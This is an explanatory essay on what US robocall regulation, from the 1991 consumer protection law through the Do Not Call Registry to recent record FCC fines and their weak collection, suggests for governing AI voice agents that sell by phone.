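# What robocall regulation teaches about governing AI agents that sell and persuade

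## How automated calls reach people, and where rules can act

A robocall is a phone call that plays a prerecorded or artificial voice, usually dialled by a machine. Some are legal and welcome, such as a school's weather closure notice or a pharmacy's prescription reminder. Others are sales calls, many of them attempts at fraud. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person, including wanted calls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Victims of phone fraud, including fraud by live callers, reported losing $1.1 billion in 2025, according to a federal figure cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026).

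Since 1991 the United States has tried to control automated calls with consent rules, a Do Not Call list, fines, signed caller IDs and duties on phone companies. Now that software can hold a sales conversation by itself, lawmakers have to decide whom it may call, what it must tell the people it calls, and how anyone can find who is behind it when something goes wrong. The earlier history is useful because lawmakers faced much the same questions about recorded sales pitches.

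### From the seller to the phone

A firm that sells home warranties by phone may run its own dialling software or hire a call centre. Either the firm or the call centre has an account with a phone company, called the originating provider, which puts the calls on the network. The account often uses VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol), which carries calls as internet data.

Decades ago a single telephone company carried a long-distance call the whole way. Now the originating provider hands the call to an intermediate provider, which may hand it to another, until it reaches the terminating provider, the company that serves the person being called. Each handover has its own contract and price, according to *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022), a study for two consumer and privacy groups. Companies mostly pick the cheapest next provider, though *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call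 Metadata Transmission* (2025) lists reliability and company policy as reasons too. *For Providers*, guidance from USTelecom, the trade association that runs the industry's call tracing, says a suspect call has usually passed through four or more companies, and sometimes nine or ten. Every company on the path earns a fraction of a cent when someone answers, whether or not the caller is honest.

A call from abroad enters through a gateway provider, the first US phone company to receive it. About nine in ten robocalls, legal and illegal combined, appear to start inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, start overseas.

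Nobody on this path sees all of it. The originating provider is best placed to know the caller, because it has a paying customer. But that customer may be a reseller, a company that sells phone service without owning a network. The reseller then deals with the warranty firm, and the originating provider may know only the reseller. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, described this arrangement in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) and proposed a separate name, "initiating provider", for the reseller. Existing rules require originating providers to know their customers but let them choose how. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC asked whether to require at least a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second phone number.

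How much the companies in the middle know is disputed. TransNexus' *Reply comments on proposed rules for gateway providers*, a software vendor's digest of the filings, reports that a coalition of businesses that place calls told the FCC in 2022 that gateway providers know neither the originator nor the recipient. That is fair as far as names go, since an intermediate provider's records hold the number shown, the length of the call and the company that passed it on. Saunders and Frascella reply that these records are enough to recognise a robocall campaign. They cite a lawsuit by North Carolina's attorney general against a small provider called Articul8. According to the complaint, Articul8 sent more than 17 million calls through one other company in a single day. More than 70% went unanswered, the 4.4 million answered calls lasted 11 seconds on average, and almost every call showed a different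 number. A provider could hardly mistake that traffic for ordinary conversation, even without knowing the caller's name. The pattern gets harder to see further along the chain, because each company mixes calls from many sources before passing them on.

The terminating provider knows its own subscriber and the last company to hand over the call. The person who picks up has only a voice and a displayed number, which may be false. As Altwlkany and colleagues explain, neither of the two main protocols for setting up calls has a built-in way to check the calling number, because their designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would use them. Showing a number that is not the caller's own is called spoofing. It is illegal when the caller means to defraud or harm, but a doctor who phones from home may legally display the surgery's number. Since 2021, US rules have required many phone companies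 to sign caller IDs digitally, under standards called STIR/SHAKEN, but a single company on the call's path that does not support the system can strip out the signature.

To identify the caller, an investigator has to start at the receiving end and ask each company in turn who passed it the call. This process, called traceback, can stop if a single record is missing or a company doesn't respond.

### What an AI voice agent adds

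An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation by itself. The older design chains three parts: speech recognition turns the person's words into text, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) composes an answer, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Newer systems use one model that takes in and produces sound, which shortens the pauses and preserves tone of voice. The operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent and sets its goal, gives the model written instructions. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, drew such instructions from recordings of a call centre's best human sellers. The instructions cover the opening, a question or two about the customer's needs, the pitch, the objections and the close. If the customer balks at the price, the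 agent stresses long-term value and mentions promotions; if the customer hesitates, it reassures them that they can cancel within a trial period. A recording plays the same message to everybody, and an interested listener typically has to press a key and wait for a human, whereas the agent can answer, adapt and close the sale in the same call.

Seven evaluators then scored calls by this agent and by human sellers without knowing which was which. The first version matched the humans at introducing itself and explaining the product, but was weaker at handling objections and pushing for a sale. One fault was too much politeness, which led the agent to let customers take over the conversation too easily. After Kaewtawee and colleagues rewrote the instructions and gave the model some extra training, its scores on those two skills rose by roughly 20%, though it stayed slightly behind the humans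 with the most difficult customer. The customers followed scripts, so the test measured technique and produced no sales figures. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Three kinds of rule and who enforces them

A disclosure rule governs what callers must tell the people they call. Callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice must already identify themselves and give a callback number, as the lawyers Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls*. For an AI voice agent, identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI, while intent disclosure tells them what the operator has instructed it to persuade them of. The telesales agent's instructions, for example, describe it as a virtual agent calling "to inform customers" about an internet package, then set it the goal of securing an installation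 appointment. It could say on every call that it is an AI without ever mentioning that goal.

Consent rules determine whom a seller may call. In the United States, most automated or artificial-voice sales calls require prior express written consent, meaning a signed agreement from the person called. Sellers also generally may not call numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, even when a person makes the call, unless they have written consent or an existing business relationship.

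Traceability rules are meant to help find the caller after a call is made. They include duties to send accurate caller ID, to check who a customer is, and to tell investigators where a call came from.

Federal agencies, states and people who receive illegal calls can all take action against robocallers. The FCC applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who calls a person in the United States, even from abroad. In February 2024 it confirmed that the Act's limits on artificial voices extend to AI voices. The FCC can set a civil fine, called a forfeiture, but must refer the case to the Justice Department to collect the money in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, first issued in 1995, and maintains the Do Not Call Registry. The states have some powers under the 1991 Act and more under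 their own laws, and their attorneys general have sued small VoIP companies as well as callers. People who receive illegal calls can also sue under the Act, ordinarily for up to $500 a violation.

The agencies overlap a good deal on consent and the Registry, but the FCC imposes most of the duties on phone companies along the call path. Whoever brings the case, a penalty can be collected only from a defendant who can be identified and has the money to pay.

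### When a call pays

A caller with no scruples about the law will keep dialling as long as the calls make money. A call pays when

p × m > c + d

Here p is the chance that the call ends in a sale, m is the profit on that sale before calling costs, c is the cost of the call, and d is the expected penalty per call. For a fraudster, m is the money stolen. The penalty d equals the legal fine multiplied by the chance that someone finds the caller, wins the case and collects. It is much smaller than the fine itself, since illegal robocallers rarely pay, according to the Congressional Research Service.

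Callers pay wholesale rates below one cent a minute to reach US mobile phones, and nothing for unanswered calls. Saunders and Frascella state that one successful fraud in half a million calls more than covers the cost of a campaign. The Articul8 traffic makes that believable. If people answered a quarter of half a million calls and stayed on the line for 11 seconds each, the calls would cost about $230 at a full cent a minute. The median victim of a phone scam in 2021 reported losing $1,200.

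That sum excludes the call-centre worker who takes over when a listener shows interest. In 2019, a contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, argued that this worker's time is the real cost, since every minute spent on one person is a minute not spent cheating someone else. The contributor began answering every robocall and talking for as long as possible, and reported that the calls fell from several a day to one every few weeks. This is one person's anecdote, but the economics behind it are sound, and an AI voice agent changes them because it can do the worker's job.

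In an illustrative case, one call in 10,000 produces a sale worth $200 in profit, so p × m is 2 cents. Dialling costs a tenth of a cent per call. One call in 200 goes through to a human closer, who spends ten minutes on it at $12 an hour, which adds one cent per call. The caller also has a one-in-a-million chance per call of paying a $1,000 penalty, so d is another tenth of a cent. Costs and expected penalty total 1.2 cents, so the caller gains 0.8 cents a call, or $8,000 on a million calls. If an AI voice agent did the closer's work equally well at half the price, the gain would rise to 1.3 cents a call.

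| Illustrative case | Gain per call, human closer | Gain per call, AI closer |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | +0.8 cents | +1.3 cents |
| Disclosure halves the chance of a sale | −0.2 cents | +0.3 cents |
| Tracing makes the penalty ten times as likely | −0.1 cents | +0.4 cents |

Either rule would be just strong enough to stop the campaign with human closers, but too weak to stop it with the AI. If the AI also sold better than the human closers, the gap would widen, because p would rise as c fell.

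Disclosure is meant to lower p by making people less likely to buy, or fall for a fraud, once they know what is talking to them and why. Experiments would need to test whether it does, and the halving in the table is only an assumption.

Consent rules affect lawful and unlawful callers differently. A lawful seller spends money obtaining consents and checking lists, which raises c, but calls people who are more likely to be interested, which raises p. A seller who ignores the rules avoids that cost and can call anyone, so the rules affect that seller only through d. Similarly, an operator who leaves out a required disclosure keeps the same p as before the rule and risks only the penalty.

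Traceability affects d directly by raising the chance that someone is penalized. It can also raise c. The FCC expects its proposed checks between phone companies to make it more expensive for bad providers to look legitimate, and more likely that others will discover them.

Phone companies have their own break-even point, which may be easier to shift. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a base fine of $2,500 per call for originating providers that fail to meet know-your-customer requirements. If a provider had a one-in-250,000 chance of paying that fine on each call, its expected cost would be one cent per call, more than it earns from carrying the call.

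## 1991 to 2009: Consent rules and the Do Not Call Registry

By 1991 a single machine could dial up to 1,000 numbers a day and play a recorded sales pitch to anyone who answered. More than 180,000 solicitors used such machines to call over seven million Americans a day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report on a bill to restrict the machines, *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991). Long-distance rates had dropped by more than 40% in a few years, so calling strangers in other states cost much less. Over 40 states had passed restrictions, but they had no power over calls from outside their borders. The FCC had considered the problem in 1980 and 1986, and both times decided to do nothing.

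### What the 1991 Act banned

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in December 1991. The Act made it illegal to call a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called had given prior express consent or the call was for an emergency. For mobile phones, pagers, hospital rooms and emergency lines, the ban also covered calls from an automatic dialling system, even if a live person then spoke. The Act also introduced the requirement that recorded callers identify themselves. The FCC could exempt non-commercial calls to homes, and some commercial ones that contained no advertisement. In private lawsuits, a court could triple the usual $500 in damages if the caller had knowingly broken the law.

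Sellers needed consent to call a home with a recording but not with a live salesperson. The Senate Commerce Committee argued that recordings were a greater nuisance because they filled up answering machines, held the line after the person had hung up, and "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways". It added that recordings spared the caller from feeling the customer's frustration. An AI voice agent can interact with the customer, but no person on the caller's end feels that frustration.

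The big telemarketing firms did not oppose the bill, since they used human callers and the ban on recordings would cost them very little. The original bill required written consent for recorded calls. The committee decided to accept spoken consent, because people who ordered goods by phone might want to agree during the call to receive a recorded message when the goods arrived. It also suggested that a live caller could ask permission at the start of a call and then switch to a recording.

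### Why company-by-company lists failed

Congress let the FCC choose how to regulate live sales calls. The agency could create a national database of people who objected to the calls, but it did not have to. *Mainstream v. FTC*, a 2004 Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, recounts that the FCC decided in 1992 that a database would cost too much and be too hard to keep accurate. The FCC instead required each seller to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call. The FTC adopted the same approach in 1995.

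This allowed every seller one call to every household. Congress counted more than 30,000 businesses selling by phone in 1991, and a person who wanted no sales calls had to tell each of them separately. Many callers ignored the request. The person had no way to check whether a company had removed the number, and could sue only after a second call from the same company within 12 months. To win, they needed notes of who had called and when, and the company could defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures for preventing such calls.

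By 2003 telemarketers were making as many as 104 million calls a day, about five times the number a decade earlier. Many used predictive diallers, software that dials ahead so that sales staff don't have to wait for an answer. When the software placed more calls than staff could take, some people picked up and heard nothing.

### How the national registry works

The FTC proposed a rule creating a single national do-not-call list in January 2002 and received more than 64,000 comments, most of them in favour. It adopted the rule that December. The FCC followed in mid-2003 with a matching rule for calls within a state and for industries outside the FTC's reach, such as banks, airlines and phone companies. Registration opened on June 27, 2003, and people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first 72 hours.

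People register a phone number online and confirm by e-mail, or call a toll-free line from that phone. Registrations originally expired after five years. A number now stays on the list until its owner deletes it or the FTC removes it because the phone company has disconnected and reassigned it.

Sellers subscribe to the registry for the area codes they want to call, according to the GAO's *Telemarketing* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office. The first five area codes are free, and in 2003 each additional one cost $25 a year, up to a maximum of $7,375. Sellers then download the listed numbers, without names, and delete them from their own call lists. At first they had to do this every three months, but since January 2005 they have had to do it at least every 31 days. Calling into an area code without paying for its list is itself a violation, and in the early years each violation could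 bring a penalty of up to $11,000. The FTC (2002) also required telemarketers to transmit caller ID and gave them a year to comply.

A company may still call people on the registry for 18 months after their last purchase from it and for three months after an inquiry, unless they tell it to stop. It may also call people who have given it written permission. Charities, political campaigns and pollsters may call listed numbers because the registry covers only calls that sell goods or services. Gallup reported in 2003 that the polling industry looked forward to fewer sales calls but feared that salespeople would start disguising their pitches as surveys.

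The registry held about 52 million numbers when enforcement began on October 1, 2003. It grew to 209.7 million by September 2011 (FTC, 2011) and to about 258.5 million by September 2025 (FTC, *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book*, 2025). The number of paying subscribers fell over the same period. About 7,100 firms had paid by June 2004, but only 3,201 paid in fiscal 2011 and roughly 1,800 to 2,100 a year from 2021 to 2025. Another 7,000 to 9,600 organisations a year now take only the free area codes. The figures don't show why the number of paying subscribers fell. Some firms may have given up phone sales or passed the work to larger call centres, and others may have stopped checking the list.

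### The free-speech challenge

Two federal court rulings nearly stopped the registry before it started. On September 23, 2003, a court in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to create it. Congress passed a law granting that authority later that month. A court in Colorado then blocked the FTC's rule for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It held that the rule did too little to protect privacy at home because it still let charities call.

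On appeal, the Tenth Circuit unanimously upheld the registry in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004). US law gives advertising less protection than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict truthful advertising for something lawful if it has a substantial interest in doing so, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction is not much broader than necessary. Nobody disputed that privacy at home and protection from fraud were substantial interests. The telemarketers argued that the registry failed the other two conditions.

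The telemarketers argued that a rule with so many exemptions could not advance privacy. The court answered that a government may address part of a problem, provided the part is large enough to matter. It used the telemarketers' estimate that an average consumer received 2.64 sales calls a week, which came to 6.85 billion calls a year for the 50 million numbers then listed. By contrast, the Supreme Court had struck down a Cincinnati ban that affected only 62 of the city's 1,500 or more newspaper racks. Some evidence also supported the exemptions. Congress had found that sales calls drew far more complaints than charitable or political ones, and the FTC reasoned that a charity has more to lose by annoying people because it wants supporters as well as money.

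The court held that the registry was not too broad, mainly because each household chose whether to join. It compared the registry to a "No Solicitation" sign in a front yard. Sellers could still advertise or write to people on the list, and people could still give individual companies permission to call. The telemarketers proposed better publicity and enforcement for the company-by-company lists, but those lists would still have allowed every seller a first call. They also suggested caller ID and call-blocking devices, which the court rejected because households would have to pay for them and telemarketers were already finding ways around them. It did not want to force consumers into "a technological arms race". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

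The judges relied mainly on a forecast, since the registry had been in force for less than five months. Their reasoning would also give less support to a ban on all sales calls, including calls to people who had not objected.

### Whether the calls fell

The FTC hoped to cut sales calls to listed numbers by 80%, a target based on anecdotal reports from Missouri, which already had its own list. GAO pointed out that there was no way to measure the reduction, because nobody had counted calls before the registry began. The evidence on the registry's effect comes mostly from surveys.

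In January 2004 the polling firm Harris Interactive surveyed 3,378 adults online about the registry. According to American City & County's *Do Not Call Registry Is Working Finds Harris Poll*, 57% had signed up. Of those, a quarter reported no telemarketing calls since signing up, 53% reported far fewer, and 6% reported the same number or more. GAO doubted that the sample represented all adults because Harris drew it from its own panel of internet users.

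Customer Care Alliance, a group of consulting companies, telephoned about 850 adults between February and April 2004 and asked how many sales calls they received. People who had registered recalled about 30 a month beforehand and six in the most recent month, matching the 80% cut that the FTC had predicted. GAO objected that the response rate was only 20% and that those who took part were older and richer than average. It also objected that most had to remember calls from more than three months earlier, and that the interviewers had wrongly described charity calls as banned. The telemarketers' estimate of 2.64 calls a week works out at about 11 a month, roughly a third of the 30 that people recalled getting before they registered.

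A comparison from the same survey depends less on memory. People who had not registered were getting 22 calls a month, compared with six for those who had, according to the FTC. But people who sign up may differ from those who don't, and the registry may have increased calls to everyone else.

The economists Goh, Hui and Png (2015), in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, used the timing of enforcement to look for signs of that second effect. Numbers registered by August 31, 2003 became off limits on October 1, while later ones had to wait three months, according to HKUST (2017), a summary from Hui's university. In places where 1% more people had joined the first wave, later registrations were 3.1% higher. The likely reason, according to Hui (2014) in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, is that the registry separated people who disliked sales calls from people who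 might buy, so telemarketers concentrated on those who hadn't registered, and more of those people then signed up. Because the study counted registrations rather than calls, it is indirect evidence that sellers were using the list.

Later surveys mostly matched the first ones. A Pew survey found that 85% of Americans were getting fewer telemarketing calls and 20% were getting none, according to Kongshaug's *Do-Not-Call List a Success ... Even for Telemarketers* (2005). In a later Harris poll, 79% of registered people reported far fewer calls or none, according to BetaNews' *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* (2006). But *Phone Survey Reveals Disappointment with Do Not Call Registry* (2005) reports that 51% of registered people told Customer Care Alliance they still got calls they thought the list should block. These findings can all be true, because someone whose calls drop from 30 a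 month to six may still resent the six, and some of those will be legal. In the first Harris poll, 68% of registered people did not know whether pollsters could still call them.

The telemarketers' own estimate may be the most useful check, because they were trying to persuade the courts that the registry did too little to justify itself. They still estimated that it would stop 40% to 60% of unwanted calls to registered people, a figure the Department of Justice could cite. Calls to registered homes very probably fell a great deal, but it is impossible to establish now whether the drop was nearer 50% or 80%.

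### Cases against named sellers

People filed 150,409 complaints in 2003, naming just over 55,000 companies, according to the FTC (2004). Fewer than 45 of those companies had more than 100 complaints each, so the agencies knew which companies to pursue first.

AT&T paid $490,000 to settle an FCC case over 438 complaints about calls to numbers on the registry and 78 alleged calls to people who had told the company to stop. At the time, another unit of AT&T was running the registry for the FTC. Primus, a smaller phone company, paid $400,000 after 98 complaints. The other 16 companies on the FCC's list, many of them mortgage lenders, received only warnings, because the FCC generally has to warn a company it doesn't license before fining it. By the end of 2004, the FCC had opened 99 investigations and closed 54 because the calls were not legally actionable. In some of those cases, the person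 who complained had been a customer and forgotten it.

Larger cases followed. DirecTV, a satellite television company, agreed in 2005 to pay $5.3 million. Its rival Dish Network settled in 2020 for $210 million, after a federal court had ordered it to pay $280 million. Since 2003 the FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted sales calls and collected nearly $400 million.

In September 2009 the FTC began requiring sellers to get a person's written agreement before playing a recorded sales pitch, whether or not the number was on the registry. A past purchase was no longer enough. The change restored the written consent requirement that the Senate committee had dropped in 1991, but only for sales recordings, and what counts as written agreement was later disputed.

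### Why the registry worked when it did

The enforcement record shows that many early telemarketers were identifiable and had money. Thousands of them paid for access to the registry, and some well-known ones paid penalties. They also relied on employees, and told the FTC that the registry might force them to lay off up to half of their staff. They had reason to exaggerate, but the warning would have made no sense if the industry had run on machines.

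No study tested whether these conditions caused the fall in calls, but simple arithmetic suggests that they helped. Suppose a salesperson earns $12 an hour and makes 20 calls an hour, so each call costs 60 cents. If one listed person in 400 would buy, at a profit of $100, a call to a listed number brings in an average of 25 cents, and the seller loses 35 cents. The seller then has reason to delete listed numbers even if nobody enforces the rule. Now suppose a recorded call costs a tenth of a cent and is a tenth as likely to produce a sale. It brings in an average of 2.5 cents, for a profit of 2.4 cents before the wages of anyone needed to complete the sale, and only the expected penalty gives the seller a reason to stop.

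That penalty was substantial for a company like AT&T. Its settlement came to about $1,000 per complaint. If one illegal call in 1,000 led to a complaint, each illegal call would have cost the company about a dollar, far more than a call could earn in either example.

Paid staff and known sellers had not been enough to limit calls, which grew fivefold while the industry had both. The registry added a rule whose violations were easy to prove. Under the old lists, an investigator had to establish that a particular person had asked a particular company to stop calling. After 2003, the main evidence was the dates of the call and the registration, and the company had to show that an exemption applied.

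It probably also helped that most sellers were in the United States. This is an inference from the early cases, which were nearly all against American companies. The 1991 Act's ban on recordings originally applied only to a "person within the United States", and Congress later extended it to callers abroad. State laws had failed because sellers could call from another state, and the federal law left the same gap for sellers calling from another country. One of the FTC's first ten registry lawsuits was against a Canadian company that had been charging Americans to put their numbers on the free list.

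## 2004 to 2026: Cheap internet calls, false numbers and unpaid fines

The Do Not Call Registry worked on sellers that had staff to pay and a known address where someone could sue them. Over the next fifteen years, internet calling made it easy to sell by phone with very few staff and no real address.

### How a call came to cost almost nothing

About fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute and an international call cost a dollar or more, according to the FCC's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information*. Phone companies rounded each call up to the next full minute, so a five-second call cost at least 25 cents. Wholesale rates for calls to US mobile phones are now below a cent a minute, and callers almost anywhere in the world can get them.

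VoIP companies competing for customers began to bill in six-second steps instead of rounding up to the next minute. This mattered a great deal to robocallers, because most people who answer a recording hang up within seconds. At one cent a minute, a six-second call costs a tenth of a cent instead of a full cent. Together, lower rates and six-second billing made a very short domestic call at least 250 times cheaper, even before allowing for inflation.

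Dialling capacity also grew. The machines that worried Congress in 1991 could each dial up to 1,000 numbers a day. In November 2020, Virtual Telecom, a company registered in Hungary and Wyoming, had 15,663 calls in progress at once, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) against it and nine related companies. If each call lasted half a minute, that would be almost 1.9 million calls an hour. Virtual Telecom sent its calls over the internet to VoIP companies that put them on the phone network, so it did not need thousands of phone lines.

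Larger phone companies had little reason to want such calls, which use capacity and bring in little money, so small VoIP companies specialized in what the trade calls "dialer traffic". The FCC describes them as businesses with rented servers, virtual offices, online sign-up and very few staff. David Frankel, head of the phone company ZipDX, told a Senate committee in 2019 that some were just one or two people who mixed robocalls in with their other business to increase their income. USTelecom's tracing group identified 270 new providers in 2023 and 275 more in 2024.

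Distance also stopped affecting the price of a call much. A caller in Budapest or Panama City could reach an American phone for about the same price as a caller in Ohio, and could hire people in a country with lower wages to close the sale. American authorities would have more trouble pursuing that caller. Some robocallers inside the United States route their calls through foreign VoIP companies to make them harder to trace, so a call that enters from abroad may have been placed by someone in the United States.

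### Why the number on the screen could be false

Before phone companies began signing caller IDs in 2021, the network generally passed on whatever number it received from the caller's equipment. This let an office display its main switchboard number on calls from every extension. The office's own phone company could have checked that the number belonged to the office, but the companies that carried the call after it had no good way to do so.

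Robocallers could make the check even harder by buying their phone numbers from one company and their outgoing calls from another. AT&T told the FCC in 2018 that many large illegal robocallers did this, typically buying the calls from a small VoIP provider. That provider would then have no records of its own showing who held the numbers.

A false number helps a robocaller because people are more likely to answer a call that looks local, and because blocking a number doesn't stop the next call if it shows a different one. Virtual Telecom and its sister companies displayed 1,051,461 different numbers in three months, choosing area codes that matched those of the people they called. Two of their phone companies advertised services for rotating numbers, and one of these services changed the number after every call.

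The Truth in Caller ID Act, signed in December 2010, bans spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Once the FCC has found the caller, it can establish this intent fairly easily. It does not have to show that anybody lost money, and it counts emotional distress as harm and escaping legal liability as something of value.

A phone company handling a call cannot tell why the caller chose the number. The same false number might be legal from one caller and illegal from another, so the Act gave phone companies no simple basis for blocking it. The intent test also did not require phone companies to check whether the number was real. Investigators could apply the test only after finding the caller, which the false number made harder. Investigators also had only two years to bring a case, until the TRACED Act, a robocall law passed in December 2019, gave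 them four.

Some investigators think regulators have paid too much attention to spoofing. *Top US Expert Slams FCC for 'Intentionally' Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, published by Commsrisk, a trade site very critical of the FCC, describes an analysis by Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years. Walker examined 1.77 million complaints that the FTC published between October 2024 and July 2025. In 74% of them, the number displayed belonged to one of 23 companies that mainly sell VoIP numbers, which appeared to control only 19% of assigned number ranges. If most callers had made up numbers, the complaints would have been spread more evenly among phone companies. Walker concludes that easily rented VoIP numbers are a bigger problem than false ones, and that spoofing may have been the main source of complaints only between 2017 and 2019.

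Walker's complaints all date from after caller ID signing began, so they are weak evidence about earlier years. Lawful sales teams also rent VoIP numbers. But the records of Virtual Telecom's group partly support the argument, because they show that one of the group's phone companies helped it buy 500,000 real numbers. The FCC still considered the caller ID misleading, because it was hard to link the numbers to the companies making the calls.

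### Complaints and calls up to 2019

Robocall complaints to the FTC peaked in fiscal 2017, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's latest report on the registry. The FTC says they have since fallen substantially, and credits its cases against VoIP companies and makers of dialling software. It still received 2.6 million complaints about unwanted sales calls in fiscal 2025, most of them about illegal robocalls.

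The FCC counts complaints separately, and its count reached a record a year after the FTC's did. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine) gives totals of 333,146 complaints in 2018, 135,268 in 2023 and 159,804 in 2024. These totals are too high because they add up four overlapping categories. A single complaint about a recorded sales call, made from a false number to someone on the registry, can count three times. The counts for each category are more useful. Those below come from the 2025 report and from the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2023).

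| Alleged violation in complaints to the FCC | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded or autodialled calls, and junk faxes | 100,104 | 58,797 | 38,657 | 33,137 |
| Sales calls to numbers on the registry | 146,730 | 106,698 | 92,043 | 73,028 |
| Misleading caller ID | 38,397 | 70,866 | 53,763 | 29,180 |

Complaints about misleading caller ID rose 85% in 2019, while the other two categories fell. That fits Walker's view that spoofing was at its worst around then, although news coverage may also have taught people to recognise it.

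The number of calls has fallen less than the number of complaints. Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* cites the Robocall Index, a monthly estimate by the call-blocking company YouMail, which put the total at 4.9 billion calls in February 2019, or 175 million a day. The index includes wanted calls, though Techdirt treats them all as scams. In April 2026 the estimate was about 140 million a day, a fifth lower. Complaints to the FCC in the three categories above fell by between 31% and 59% from 2019 to 2024.

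Two months are weak evidence of a trend, but some people have clearly given up complaining. One Techdirt reader, who reported getting four to ten robocalls a day despite being on the registry, had not bothered to file a complaint for years. By early 2019, robocalls alone outnumbered all telemarketing calls in 2003.

### Three record fines

The FCC answered with fines, and between 2018 and 2023 it repeatedly broke its own record for a robocall fine. In 2018 it fined Adrian Abramovich and two marketing companies $120 million for up to 98 million calls in three months. In 2021 it fined John Spiller, Jakob Mears and their companies, known together as Rising Eagle, $225 million for about a billion calls. That was then the agency's largest fine, according to *FCC's Acting Chairwoman Rosenworcel to Continue the Agency's Anti-Robocall Work*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The FCC (2023) refused Rising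 Eagle's request to reconsider the fine.

The third record fine, $299,997,000, was against Virtual Telecom, Sumco Panama and eight related companies. They made about 5.19 billion calls to 550 million phone numbers between January and March 2021. That is around 58 million calls a day, more than half the telemarketing industry's daily total in 2003.

The recordings offered to extend the listener's car warranty. Anyone who pressed 1 reached an operator, who asked about the car and then transferred the call to a company selling vehicle service contracts. Neither the callers nor those companies could extend an existing warranty. Pressing 2 was supposed to stop the calls but didn't. In a sample the FCC checked, 36% of the calls had gone to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry.

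Two of the people behind the scheme, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already under court orders banning them from telemarketing. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022), which proposed the fine, they hid their involvement behind companies in several countries, with friends and assistants running the accounts. Other people signed contracts or appeared as company officers but had little else to do with the business. Cox told the FCC in a deposition that he had sold his 90% share of Virtual Telecom for one dollar in 2017.

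The FCC based the fine on 33,333 of the 5.19 billion calls. In large cases it verifies a sample of calls and fines the caller only for those. According to *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the agency started with $4,500 a call, or $149,998,500, then doubled it because the callers had displayed false local numbers. At $9,000 each, all the calls would have brought a fine of nearly $47 trillion, more than the annual output of the US economy. The FCC appears to have chosen the sample size to reach a total of about $300 million.

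This way of setting fines gives the largest callers something like a volume discount. The comparison below includes Scott Rhodes, a Montana man whom the FCC fined for 4,959 malicious calls from false numbers.

| Caller | Year of fine | Fine | Calls in the scheme | Fine per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes | 2021 | $9.9 million | 4,959 | about $2,000 |
| Abramovich | 2018 | $120 million | up to 98 million | $1.22 |
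| Rising Eagle | 2021 | $225 million | about 1 billion | about 23 cents |
| Sumco Panama | 2023 | $300 million | 5.19 billion | 5.8 cents |

Even 5.8 cents a call would have been enough to ruin most robocallers, provided they paid.

### What the government collected

In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* used a freedom of information request to find out how much the FCC had collected in fines. *Robocallers Fined $208 Million by FCC* (Harton, 2019) reports that the agency had imposed $208 million in fines over the previous four years for robocalls and other illegal sales calls, and had collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 30,000. A spokesman said the agency had passed every unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

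The Abramovich fine made up more than half of the $208 million, and the FCC had sent it to the Justice Department only in August 2018. But the government had also collected less than 0.01 percent of the rest.

The FTC did much better, collecting $121 million of $1.5 billion, or about 8%, probably in part because it pursued more companies with money, like the satellite television firms described earlier. It also takes telemarketing cases to court from the start, or has the Justice Department do so, whereas the FCC first spends months or years producing an order that somebody else has to enforce.

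The FCC's record did not improve after 2019. It issued two robocall fines in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023, according to Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government*. It issued one more in 2024, against a political consultant who had used an AI-cloned voice. All eight are on the FCC's list of unpaid fines that it has sent to the Justice Department, along with two from 2018.

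The Justice Department had pursued only two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023. In the others, according to the Congressional Research Service, it often could not find the callers or decided other work was more important. Some cases were also old by the time they arrived. The FCC fined a California telemarketer, Kenneth Moser, in 2020 but did not refer the case until March 2023.

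In March 2024 a federal court ordered Rhodes to pay the full $9.9 million. The law firm Wiley described this in *FCC's Spring Cleaning Initiative Signals More Robocall Enforcement Activity Ahead* as the first time the Justice Department had successfully enforced an FCC fine against an illegal robocaller. The Congressional Research Service counts the money as recovered. But the FCC told Congress that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any such penalties in 2024, so Rhodes had evidently paid nothing by the end of that year.

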